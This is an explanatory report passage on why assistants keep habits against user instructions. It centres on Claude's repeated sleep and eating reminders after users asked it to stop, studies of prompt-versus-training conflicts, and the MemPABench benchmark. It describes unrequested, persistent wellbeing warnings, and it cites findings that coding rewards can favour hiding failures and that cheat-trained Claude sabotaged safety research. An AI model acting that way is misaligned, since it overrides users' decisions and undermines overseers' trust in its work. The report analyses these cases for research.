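There may still be a real difference, because the word "goblin" can be reused unchanged in answers about tax or software. Honesty might require admitting a failed test in one conversation and telling a user that their business plan is weak in another, so the model has to recognise each situation and work out what to do. Other rewards may also work against honesty. A coding task that rewards passing tests can reward hiding a failure, while a stray goblin in the explanation probably doesn't lower the reward. This is a guess,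 but researchers are developing ways to check such guesses. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common.

Intended traits do sometimes spread. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI study in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved models on a range of alignment tests. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. The model improved in subjects the training hadn't covered and held up better against prompts designed to push it into a bad persona. The approach had much weaker effects on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data wasn't good enough for those models,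 and that newer models had less room to improve.

The choice of training examples also seems to matter. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test results, but it didn't improve the models' behaviour in separate audits. If saved instructions work the same way, a company that trains a model to follow formatting rules can't assume the model will also act on a note about an allergy.

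## Claude's reminders to sleep and its repeated health warnings

In spring 2026 many users complained that Anthropic's Claude kept telling them to go to bed while they were working, often at the wrong time of day. Some couldn't get it to stop. Anthropic doesn't seem to have wanted this habit any more than OpenAI wanted the goblins. But a reminder to sleep is sometimes good advice, so it is less obvious that Claude should drop it as soon as a user objects.

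### What users reported

Hundreds of people on Reddit had described the reminders by mid-May, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Fortune, 2026). Claude simply told some users to "get some rest". It wrote to one user, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight". Another said Claude often did this at about 8:30 in the morning and suggested resuming the work "in the morning". Some people found the reminders thoughtful and others annoying.

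PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (27 May 2026) traces the habit back to at least March and to models from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7. It describes Claude trying to end a user's late-night coding session because "your work will be better after some sleep". The article's writer had never received such a reminder. These accounts all come from users, who post strange replies far more often than ordinary ones, so they can't show how common the reminders were.

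Sam McAllister, an Anthropic employee, responded on X that the behaviour was a "bit of a character tic" and that the company was "hoping to fix it in future models". Users had guessed that Anthropic was deliberately promoting healthy habits, or saving computing power by shortening their sessions. Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks both unlikely, partly because Claude has no data on how much a person uses it. But Claude can see how long the current conversation is, which weakens that argument. McAllister's statement is better evidence, because a company that had added the reminders on purpose would be unlikely to say it hoped to fix them.

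Claude may get the hour wrong because it doesn't have the correct time. Anthropic's published system prompt has a slot for the current date and time, but the slot's name doesn't show whether the product fills in the hour or adjusts for the user's time zone. If the product fills in the slot only once, the time also becomes outdated. When someone returns at 8:30 a.m. to a chat from the night before, the context still contains all of last night's text, including any remarks about being tired. This is a guess, but it would explain why Claude might suggest resuming "in the morning" when it was already morning.

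In June 2026 Justine Moore, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, similarly complained that Claude kept bringing up an old remark of hers about not eating, even after she had asked it to stop. This too is one user's report. Unlike the sleep reminders, the remark could only have come from something Moore had written.

### Whether later models changed

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, two weeks after the Fortune article, which was probably too little time for a change in training. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026), the company reported good scores for supporting users' autonomy and for acting in their best interest. These two aims can conflict when a user doesn't want sleep reminders, so good scores on both don't predict whether the model will give them.

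Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, a report on how the company tested the model, gives mental health results that are generally as good as those of Opus 4.7 or better. The Opus 5 card puts user wellbeing results at about the level of Opus 4.8. These results mainly concern how Claude treats people who may be at risk, so a model could do well on them and still tell a healthy programmer to sleep at noon. There seems to be no public count of sleep reminders before and after McAllister's statement, so it is unknown whether Anthropic fixed the tic.

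Anthropic's system prompts are weak evidence that the reminders to sleep had become rarer. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page with the prompts in English, contains three versions, from July, October and November. By October Anthropic had added a line against several verbal habits, including asides set off by em dashes, but it never added one against mentioning sleep to the wellbeing section. It could easily have done so if many users were still complaining. The evidence is weak because Anthropic doesn't publish everything it puts in the context.

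### What custom instructions achieved

Users tried telling Claude to stop, both directly and in its custom instructions. PCWorld reports mixed results, with some people saying that Claude obeyed and others that it kept scolding them. The article passes on a suggested instruction, without guaranteeing that it will work. The instruction forbids comments on sleep, energy, time of day or wellbeing, as well as suggestions to take breaks, and ends with "Stay focused on the task."

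Since custom instructions are always in the context, failed retrieval can't explain the cases where they didn't work. Some of the apparent successes may have been luck. Suppose a user gets a reminder in one session out of five and then adds an instruction that has no effect. The chance of getting no reminders in the next seven sessions is 0.8⁷, or about 21%, so about one such user in five might tell others that the instruction works. As with the em dashes, an instruction that made the reminders much rarer could still look like a failure to anyone who got one.

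The suggested text also bans far more than most people who paste it probably want. Someone annoyed by bedtime reminders may still want to be warned that a planned painkiller dose is too high, and "wellbeing" could cover that warning. A narrower rule, such as "Don't tell me to sleep or take breaks", would still allow other warnings.

### Habits in the weights

Jan Liphardt, a Stanford bioengineering professor quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thinks Claude may just be repeating what people write in similar situations, because it was trained on "25,000 books on humans' need [for] sleep". This could explain where the phrases come from, but not why Claude would use them so much more than other models trained on similar books.

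Anthropic's *The persona selection model* offers a possible answer, though it doesn't discuss the sleep reminders. According to this theory, a model learns in pretraining to simulate the people and characters who appear in text. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, but doesn't fundamentally change it. When training rewards a behaviour, the model also learns what sort of character would behave that way. Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, as if it had learned that the Assistant was malicious. This didn't happen when the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, because cheating on request isn't a sign of malice.

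Anthropic trains Claude to be warm and empathetic. A warm character in a novel might tell a friend who is working at one in the morning to go to bed, so the model could pick up the reminders along with the warmth, even if no training example contained one. If so, Claude should also do other things such a character would do, like praise the day's work or suggest drinking some water. This fits one user's report in *Claude Keeps Telling You to Go to Sleep*, a blog post for independent developers, of Claude telling someone that they had "done enough for today", also at 8:30 in the morning.

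The theory explains the first reminder better than the third. A considerate friend usually stops when asked, so a caring character could just as easily have stopped. It's easy to find a character that fits after the fact, and the theory would be more convincing if it had predicted the reminders. Anthropic is confident that the theory captures an important part of how assistants behave, but not that it is complete or will stay true as the later stages of training grow.

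If the theory is right, it might help users to give a reason that a caring character would respect, such as "I work nights, so help me stay focused until six." Like the researchers' fix for cheating, this would change what the behaviour implies about the character. Nobody seems to have tested it on the sleep reminders.

### Wellbeing text in the system prompt

Leo Derikiants, who runs Mind Simulation Lab, an independent AI lab, suggested to Fortune that hidden instructions might be responsible. The published prompt for Opus 4.7, one of the models in the complaints, allows a partial check. The wellbeing section of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) covers suicide, self-harm, disordered eating and signs of psychosis. It doesn't mention sleep or breaks in either the launch version or the November one.

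Some of its general wording could still encourage the reminders. In unclear cases, Claude should try to make sure that the person is "approaching things in a healthy way", and it should keep caring for their "mental and physical wellbeing throughout the conversation". A model could take either line as a reason to comment on a late night. The launch version also instructs Claude to work on a task until the answer is complete instead of stopping partway, which discourages them.

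The rule on disordered eating is more relevant to Moore's complaint. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude must not give specific diet or exercise targets anywhere else in the conversation. One early remark can therefore affect the rest of the conversation, though the rule doesn't require Claude to raise the subject. If Claude took Moore's comment for such a sign, it had a reason to keep the comment in mind long after she had moved on. Busy people often skip lunch, and the prompt doesn't explain how to tell a sign of illness from an ordinary remark.

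Another possible influence is system prompt text that discourages users from depending on Claude. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompts for two later models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The Fable 5 prompt told Claude not to thank people for reaching out, invite them to keep talking or repeat that it was willing to talk, and the Fable 5.1 prompt dropped these rules. Rules against prolonging conversations might lead a model to end them early. But these rules can't have started the habit unless similar text was in a part of the earlier prompts that Anthropic didn't publish, because Fable 5 came out in June, three months after the first reports, and the wellbeing text for Opus 4.7 contains no such rules.

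Claude may receive instructions that aren't in its published prompt. Willison found that Fable 5.1 had rules for ending a conversation that the published prompt didn't contain. When he asked where they came from, the model described further blocks that the product adds for memory, search and other features. A model's account of its own context isn't always reliable, but the published prompt clearly wasn't everything it had received. In long chats, Anthropic also attaches a reminder to the user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions. The prompt for Opus 4.7 explains the reminder's purpose but doesn't give its text. Newswav's *Anthropic explains Claude's 'go to bed' messages as quirky AI trait* reports that the advice to sleep tends to appear after long chats, which is also when Anthropic's reminder would appear.

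Derikiants's second explanation was conversation length. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and it may start to use closing phrases like "good night" as a conversation nears that limit. If so, the advice to sleep should appear at around the same conversation length whatever the time of day, and it should be rare in short chats late at night.

### A remark that keeps coming back

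The sleep reminders reached too many people to depend on anything in their personal memories. Moore's case is different because her remark must have been in the context each time Claude mentioned it. But its presence alone wouldn't make Claude mention it, so something in the weights or the prompt must also have led Claude to treat it as a reason for concern.

A user can't tell from the reply whether such a remark came from earlier in the same chat, from a memory file or from a search of old chats. Claude doesn't store health information by default, but it may not treat a comment about missing lunch as health information. Searching past chats could create a loop, because each time the user objects, they add more text about not eating to the chat history, and a later search about food becomes more likely to return that text.

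Claude may also save the remark but treat the request to stop as applying only to that day's conversation, so the next conversation starts with the remark alone. Saving the request as a rule helps, but a rule like "Never mention that I wasn't eating" puts the subject back into the context whenever the product includes the rule. The experiments on banned words suggest that such a rule usually works anyway, but not always. Deleting the stored remark is safer, since Claude can't repeat something it no longer receives.

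### A test that would tell the sources apart

Developers can use Claude without the consumer app and write the system prompt themselves, so a researcher could remove the possible causes one at a time. The researcher would write a fixed set of user messages for a long coding session, with a stored note in which the user mentions not having eaten. Each condition would use the same messages, and the researcher would count the replies that mention sleep, rest or food without being asked. If only one source is responsible, the results should look like this:

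| Change | Habit in the weights | Wellbeing text in the prompt | Stored remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the wellbeing text | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Delete the stored remark | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Remove both | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Use another model with the same text | Changes | Continues | Continues |

Reminders about sleep and food should be counted separately because they may have different sources. The researcher should run the session at different clock times and lengths to check whether the advice depends on the time or on how long the conversation is. Halfway through, the user should ask Claude to stop. Reminders before that request show Claude's default behavior, and any after it show Claude reverting to the habit. These also need separate counts, because a change in training could make the first reminder rarer without making Claude any better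 at stopping when asked.

Removing one cause at a time can mislead if two causes are each enough on their own. Suppose Claude has a trained habit of commenting on food and its prompt also encourages this. Removing the prompt text changes nothing, because the habit is still there, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the text was harmless. The researcher therefore needs to include the third row of the table and repeat the whole set on more than one model. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 20% of conversations to 10%, at the usual significance level, requires about 200 conversations per condition. A fall from 2% to 1% requires about 2,300.

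An outside researcher could test only the published prompt, so a negative result wouldn't rule out the text that Anthropic keeps private as a cause. Anthropic could test the full prompt, and it already examines the effects of the prompt and of training separately. Its system card for Fable 5 reports that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Updates to the system prompt largely dealt with this while the company worked on a fix in training. In tests of the next version on claude.ai, Anthropic found that the prompt's safety instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests.

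Until someone runs the test, the weights are the most likely source of the sleep reminders. The reminders appeared with more than one model, and Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) dates the release of Opus 4.7 to 16 April, after the first reports. McAllister also spoke of a fix in future models, whereas Anthropic can edit a system prompt without waiting for a new model. For Moore's complaint, the stored remark is the first thing to check, because a user can delete it and see whether the warnings stop. Users can also switch off Claude's search of past chats to see whether the remark was coming from there.

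### Whether Claude should say it at all

There is a good case for some concern. People absorbed in their work often underrate how tired they are, and tiredness can lead to serious mistakes, such as a programmer deleting the wrong database. Anthropic's post on protecting users' wellbeing also describes the company's efforts to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. An assistant that raises only welcome subjects would be sycophantic in this sense. Sleeping very little without feeling tired can also be a sign of mania, which Claude's prompt instructs it to watch for. A person in that state may be the least likely to want a comment about it.

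An unrequested reminder to sleep can be wrong for the user. For example, a doctor might tell a user with a diagnosed sleep disorder to stay out of bed until two in the morning, because lying awake makes their insomnia worse. The user explains this to Claude and asks it not to mention bedtime, but at midnight Claude tells them to get some rest. That advice suits most people but contradicts this user's treatment. Claude has also overruled an adult on a matter that is theirs to decide, without knowing anything that the user and their doctor don't.

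Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 puts wellbeing ahead of the task when someone is in crisis, but it also includes an instruction to treat people as capable adults and respect their ability to make informed decisions. These fit together well enough if Claude can tell a crisis from a late night. Claude's advice at 8:30 in the morning to go to bed suggests that it sometimes can't tell the difference.

The value of a reminder depends largely on whether it gives the user new information. The first one may, since people lose track of time. By the third, the user has heard the advice and rejected it, so repeating it only annoys them. But if the user with insomnia mentioned that they hadn't slept for two days and were about to drive home, Claude should warn them despite the instruction, because their doctor's advice about bedtime was never meant to cover driving without sleep. How far a user may switch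 off this kind of warning depends partly on which instructions outrank others. Claude should still follow a request to stop bedtime reminders during ordinary work, because doing so carries little risk.

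## Experiments that set the prompt against the model's weights

Users' complaints rarely include everything the model had in its context. In an experiment, the researcher writes the whole prompt, so the model certainly received the text, without any storage or retrieval step that could fail. In the basic design, the researcher puts a statement in the prompt that contradicts what the model learned in training, asks about it, and counts how often the answer follows each source. For example, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tell models that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital. A model that answers "London" is following the prompt rather than its weights, which would give "Warsaw".

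If a prompt falsely names another city as Poland's capital, a model that answers "Warsaw" from its training is also correct. Such experiments are therefore an imperfect guide to how models treat saved instructions, because a model may be right to ignore a false sentence but is wrong to use bullet points after the user has banned them.

### False documents and well-known facts

Early studies of these conflicts seemed to contradict each other. In one, models ignored the contradicting text about 47% of the time, and in another they accepted it about 96% of the time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that researchers had been mixing up three situations. In the first, the model sees only a document and a question, and the quality of the document matters most. This would account for the two figures, since the 47% came from passages in which researchers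 had swapped one name for another, leaving clues to the original, and the 96% came from fluent passages. In the second, the model's trained answer is also explicitly involved, and it matters how well established the fact is. In the third, the task itself specifies which source to use, an idea that Jeripity Venkata takes from *Task Matters* (2025).

The experiment used 450 questions, many of them about who directed or wrote something. Jeripity Venkata sorted them by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, as a stand-in for how often the fact appeared in training. Each question came with a false sentence that named another person or thing of the same kind. When the models saw only this sentence before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. To make the models draw on what they had learned in training, Jeripity Venkata had each one answer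 the question first, then told it that a new source disagreed and asked again. The first three columns of figures show how often the models then followed the false sentence. The last column comes from a separate run of 100 questions, in which the prompt included an instruction to use the model's own knowledge instead of the document.

| Model | Obscure subject | Medium | Well-known subject | Told to use its own knowledge |
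|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

All the models followed the false sentence less often for well-known subjects than for obscure ones, though the difference was tiny for Gemini. Llama's rate fell from 0.846 for obscure subjects to 0.538 for well-known ones, a drop of about 1.6 in log-odds. Across the five models, each 2.7-fold increase in a subject's page views cut the odds of following the false sentence by 31% to 40%. This roughly matches the log-odds formula if more frequent exposure in training raises the prior odds and the sentence in the prompt shifts the log-odds by the same amount each time.

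Llama doesn't fit the three regimes neatly. Even when it hadn't answered before seeing the false sentence, it followed the sentence for 94.7% of obscure subjects but only 72.0% of well-known ones. That drop is about 1.9 in log-odds, so fame mattered at least as much here, where it wasn't expected to, as where it was. Jeripity Venkata partly attributes this to absurd false answers, such as an ancient Assyrian king being the father of US senator Rand Paul.

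The table's results may reflect both the model's weights and a tendency to stick to what it has already said, because its earlier answer is in the conversation when it sees the false sentence. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 84.0% of the time when its earlier answer appeared as its own reply, and 98.2% of the time when the prompt only told it what it had answered. A model seems to hold to a trained answer more strongly once it has given that answer in the conversation.

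The wording of the task had by far the largest effect. When the prompt said to answer only from the document, all five models gave the false answer in it essentially every time, even for famous subjects. So a strong trained association doesn't stop a recent model from following a clear instruction in the prompt. If an assistant doesn't follow an equally clear saved rule, such an association can't be the whole explanation.

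### Words with a new meaning

Redefining a word comes closer to what a user does with a saved rule, because a definition isn't true or false. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, borrows the idea of the Stroop test, in which people see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the colour of the ink. In one of Wang's prompts, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to give a word related to "doctor" using only the glossary. "Forest" follows the instruction, while "hospital" comes from the ordinary meaning. The score is

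log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

so a positive score means that the model prefers "forest". As a control, Wang replaced "doctor" with "class", which has no strong link to hospitals. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, scored 16.78 with "class" and 8.03 with "doctor". The ordinary meaning had therefore cost the instruction 8.75, yet a score of 8.03 still makes "forest" about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital". Anyone who read only the answer would see no sign of a conflict.

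That was an unusually strong case. Across 176 words and 11 open models of up to 9 billion parameters, the instructed word's lead over the familiar one shrank by an average of 1.31 to 2.71 in log-odds, depending on the model. The reduction was larger when the familiar answer was normally more likely, except when the glossary gave a word its opposite meaning. A reduction of 2 makes no visible difference when the instructed word leads by 8. If it led by only 1, the same reduction would lower its share, in a choice between the two words, from 73% to 27%.

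In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested how well a model follows a redefinition when other text comes after it. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence like "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 word pairs, the redefinition raised the average probability of the new word ("letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual one ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

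They then added a sentence between the redefinition and the incomplete sentence. When the added sentence used "mouse" in the ordinary way, as in "The mouse eats crumbs", the model again preferred "mouse". Without a redefinition, the same kind of sentence had almost no effect. Goworek and Dubossarsky point out that the redefinition and the sentence that undoes it are both in the prompt, and the weights supply only the default. The experiment shows how text in the prompt can return a model to its default, though it tested only one model and only its prediction of the next word.

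A long chat contains plenty of such text, much of it written by the assistant. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3 wrote a detailed tutorial on nested Python functions. When the user asked it to reflect on its response, it wrote another tutorial in the same style. One example can't show how often this happens, but it fits with GPT-5.5 defending an answer more firmly when the answer appeared as its own reply. If a user bans lists halfway through a chat, the lists already in it may make the assistant less likely to comply.

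### How fine-tuning shifts the balance

*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on instructions first increased and then reduced a model's reliance on the context, even though such training should teach it to use what the user gives it. When the context conflicted with what was stored in Llama2-7B's weights, the model's reliance on the context rose from 30% to 60% during fine-tuning and then fell to about 35%, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving.

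They explain this decline by distinguishing two kinds of training example. A passage might say that someone called Emmy loved playing the violin, and the model needs the passage to answer a question about her instrument. If the passage is about Einstein, the model may already know the answer. Early in training, the model makes its largest errors on examples like Emmy's, so it learns to rely more on the passage. Once it handles those well, it can still reduce its error on examples like Einstein's by drawing on what it knows, and it relies less on the passage. Removing the training examples that had no passage didn't prevent the decline.

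The same rise and fall appeared in a task with no factual answer. The prompt asked for a phrase ending in "heavy" and supplied the opening words "Absence makes the heart grow", which the model would usually complete with "fonder". Compliance rose from 40% to 70% before it declined. This part of the study most closely resembles a saved instruction, since "heavy" is right only because the user asked for it.

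Later work confirms that the choice of training data matters. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three common datasets depended on text from the user, and suggests that this teaches models to give the user's words less weight. The published version adds that the loss of context-awareness appears when researchers put the prompt in the chat template, the markup that separates the user's text from the model's. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models fine-tuned on examples with supporting text rely more on such text. But in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), Qwen3 models fine-tuned with more context generally did worse when the context was missing or wrong.

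Nobody has found a general rule for whether fine-tuning makes a model more or less likely to follow the prompt over what it has memorised. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared three small models before and after instruction tuning. The models followed a short false sentence 65% to 87% of the time before tuning and 22% to 37% of the time after it. When a fluent passage made the same false claim, the tuned models still followed it 88% to 99% of the time. Fouilhé and colleagues, who tested 31 models, found that further training after pretraining made Qwen3 models give their memorised answer 12.7 percentage points less often on average. It made one version of Mistral's Ministral-3 do so 20.9 points more often and another 5.0 points less often. In *Rewired or Gated?*, tuning had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5 from the one Fouilhé and colleagues found in Qwen3,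 though the prompts differed. Changing only the form of the question could shift the result by up to 95 points, so a single percentage from one of these tests is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

### Where in the model the conflict plays out

Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to the token it is working on. Some heads mainly push the answer towards the prompt, and others towards stored facts. Pandere and colleagues tested this by suppressing the five heads in each model that most favoured the prompt. In the versions without instruction tuning, the rate of following the false sentence fell by 83 percentage points in Gemma, 41 in Qwen and 31 in Llama. Suppressing five random heads from the same part of the network changed almost nothing. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured stored facts raised the rate by 4 to 25 points.

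Mostly the same attention heads mattered before and after tuning, so tuning seems to have changed how strongly they act rather than built a new mechanism. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports something similar in models that read images. When a picture conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, a few heads in the upper layers determine which one the output follows. Attention in these models pushes the output toward the picture, while the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, push it toward stored knowledge.

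Fouilhé and colleagues cite earlier work in which heads changed roles when the conflict changed slightly. Wang's experiments also suggest that the model has to retain a word's new meaning as well as suppress the old one. Wang copied internal activations from the neutral version of a prompt into the version with the familiar word, which restored nearly all of the instructed answer's lost lead over the familiar one. When one of those activations came from a different prompt, the familiar answer still became less likely, but the instructed answer's likelihood fell even more, so its lead shrank. These experiments covered only words redefined as their opposites, in models of 1 to 2 billion parameters.

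All of this evidence concerns the choice of a single word. It doesn't show that the same heads determine whether a reply has bullet points, so it is too early to attribute a broken style rule to weak "context heads".

### From facts to habits

A model has good reason to doubt a short sentence that contradicts a known fact, but no such reason to doubt "Don't use bullet points", because the user decides what the user wants. Wang similarly argues that when someone defines a word for the length of a document, a model shouldn't average that definition with the usual meaning, because the person is setting the meaning rather than giving uncertain evidence about it. The rates at which models reject false documents therefore don't apply to saved instructions, and the results on redefined words are a better guide. A note about a peanut allergy does state a fact, but the weights contain no competing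 fact about what this user can eat, so the note conflicts with the usual recipe instead.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), GPT-4o was told to summarise what documents said without correcting them. In two examples, the summary stated the opposite of the document's claim and gave no sign of the change. The paper attributes this to a priority learned in alignment training. That is plausible, but the examples alone don't show whether the cause was such a priority or the model's knowledge of the subject.

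A habit also affects a whole reply, while a factual test usually ends after one answer. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) allows a rough comparison of the two because it tests several kinds of instruction that go against the conventions of fine-tuning data. On the English questions, all 22 models scored lower on unconventional formatting than on giving answers contrary to fact. Claude 4 Opus scored 47.5% on formatting and 85.2% on answers contrary to fact, and GPT-5 scored 72.7% and 76.5%. The formatting part has only 41 English questions, and some, such as a request for varied advice with no bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks, may be hard for reasons other than habit.

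The number of places where a habit can appear doesn't by itself explain why the habit is hard to drop. In the same benchmark, 16 of the 22 models did better at writing code without comments than at answering contrary to fact, even though a program has many places for a comment. Perhaps they had seen so much uncommented code that they could easily produce it. These models date from 2025, but the problem persists. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of recent AI agents, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check except those for instructions about behaviour. That share partly reflects the test's design, because *MultiVerse* adds such instructions to tasks that a reference model could otherwise solve. Agents most often broke rules about the content and format of replies, when to ask questions and which procedures to follow.

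The idea that an instruction and a habit pull against each other with different strengths carries over much better. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, told Qwen-2.5-14B to solve school maths problems as a weak student would. It still got 91% right, nearly the same as when they told it to act as a strong student. They then calculated the model's scores for each possible next token twice, once with the instruction and once with an ordinary assistant prompt, and exaggerated the difference:

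new score = ordinary score + (1 + α) × (instructed score − ordinary score)

With α = 0 the model behaves as usual, and with α = 2 the instruction's effect is three times as large. At α = 2 the "weak student" got only 11% right. The instruction had been pushing the model in the right direction, but too weakly. In the invented example from the start of this report, an instruction lowers a habit's log-odds from 4 to 1. Tripling its effect would lower them to −5, and the habit would appear less than 1% of the time instead of 73%.

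Turning up every instruction has drawbacks. At the same setting, the "strong student" also fell from 92.5% to 75.5%, and the model followed ordinary instructions about length and format less well than before. The method requires changing the model's raw scores, which someone using ChatGPT can't do.

Stronger defaults also seem to be harder for a prompt to override outside factual questions. This pattern appears for well-known subjects in Jeripity Venkata's work, for most of the redefined words in Wang's, and in Rana's test of banned words. The prompts in Wang's and Rana's tests contain no false claim that the model could reject.

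Reinforcement learning may give habits a further advantage. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied a conflict between actions instead of facts. They trained tiny models on a puzzle game in which a key usually opens a chest. If the key fails, either it has jammed or the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. When 5% of locks have changed and a working key jams 20% of the time, the probability that the lock has changed after k failures is

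0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

This gives probabilities of 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer at almost exactly these rates, 22% and 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning made them more decisive rather than more stubborn. They then chose the hammer 10% and 77% of the time, which is closer to the best strategy of trying the key twice and then switching.

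The result was different when the pretraining games rarely showed anyone switching at the right moment. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 training runs learned it. Training kept rewarding the key, which usually works, and cut the small probability the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level. When a run learned it, it usually did so for all nine tested pairs of obstacles and tools.

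If large assistants learn in a similar way, training could strengthen a habit like writing lists because replies without lists are too rare for the model to discover that they can also score well. The remedy would be to train the model on more unusual user requests and reward it for following them. However, a 10-million-parameter model in a puzzle game is very different from ChatGPT, and it reacts to failures instead of obeying a user. Tests that give an agent a user's preference directly, such as MemPABench, are closer to how an assistant receives instructions from a user.

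## MemPABench, a test that separates forgetting from habit

The benchmark MemPABench distinguishes cases where a user's preference never reached the model from cases where the model received it but followed a habit instead. It covers personal agents, assistants that work for one person over months and can act for them, for example by sending messages or changing a calendar. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran four models with no memory, with four kinds of memory, and in an oracle condition that rules out forgetting.

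### An earlier test of stated preferences

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a forerunner of MemPABench. PrefEval pairs 1,000 preferences with questions whose usual answers would go against them. For instance, someone who has said they don't like jazz later asks for travel tips for New Orleans. The researchers inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated chat between the preference and the question. In the basic test, the whole conversation stayed in the context, so no memory system could lose the preference.

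After only ten turns of other conversation, most models followed fewer than 10% of the preferences. On questions about restaurants, adding one sentence that reminded the model to consider what the user had said raised Gemini 1.5 Pro from 7% to 91% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 7% to 45%. This suggests the models could often retrieve the preference but rarely did so without a reminder. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped either model, but OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, still reached 98% with it. These models all date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current models perform.

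In PrefEval, models also sometimes acknowledged a preference and then recommended something that violated it. This happened mainly after a reminder or a search had helped the model notice the preference. PrefEval mostly covers what an assistant recommends, whereas MemPABench covers how it does its work, where a model has its own habits whatever the subject.

### The users and their preferences

MemPABench uses 14 preferences in four groups:

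| Group | What the preferences cover | Example of the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Expression style | Tone, length, emotional engagement, explaining terms | *Terse* or *Detailed* |
| Disclosure | Giving reasons, admitting uncertainty, reporting progress | *Show* or *Hide* the reasons |
| Initiative and autonomy | Acting without approval, unprompted contact, extra work, number of options, response to obstacles | *Low* or *High* unprompted contact |
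| Information flow | Asking for missing details, handling several topics at once | *Organize* all topics or take them *One-at-a-time* |

Each user has one setting for each preference at work and another for personal life, which makes 28 settings per user and 112 in all. The two settings differ in 18 of 56 cases. For example, one user wants short answers at work and detailed ones at home.

The researchers based the four users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, using the scripts as evidence of how each character likes others to treat them. They changed the names so that a model couldn't rely on what it knew about the shows. This worked, because models that saw only the disguised profiles guessed 46.4% of the settings correctly, close to the 45.2% expected from random guessing. For 25 of the 112 settings, the scripts gave too little or conflicting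 evidence, so the researchers chose the setting themselves.

Each user has 99 sessions with the assistant, spread over four months of an invented life. In 94 of them, a Gemini model plays the user live, reacting to what the assistant does without ever naming a preference. After the assistant texts someone without asking, for example, the user objects that anything going out to another person "needs to be run past me first". The other five sessions follow a script in which something goes wrong and the user changes a preference, stating the new rule explicitly. In one of these, the assistant handles three errands in a single reply, a cheap flight goes unbooked, and the user tells it to work on just the first item from now on.

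The simulated users respond to the assistant's manner every time it matters, while a real person might silently put up with a long answer. Two human annotators read 112 of the sessions and found that the user's reactions conveyed the preference in 99.3% of them. A lack of evidence therefore can't explain why a memory system learns little from these sessions, and a real chat history would probably contain less evidence.

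### What the test measures

At the end of the four months, the researchers test each preference with a probe. This is a short new session whose task forces the assistant to choose between the settings. The assistant can't see the earlier conversations, so it knows about the user only what its memory supplies. It declares its choice by calling a tool with the name of one setting, and then continues with the task. Let z be 1 if the choice matches the user's preference and 0 if it doesn't. The three measures of selection are

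selection accuracy = sum of z over all final probes ÷ number of final probes

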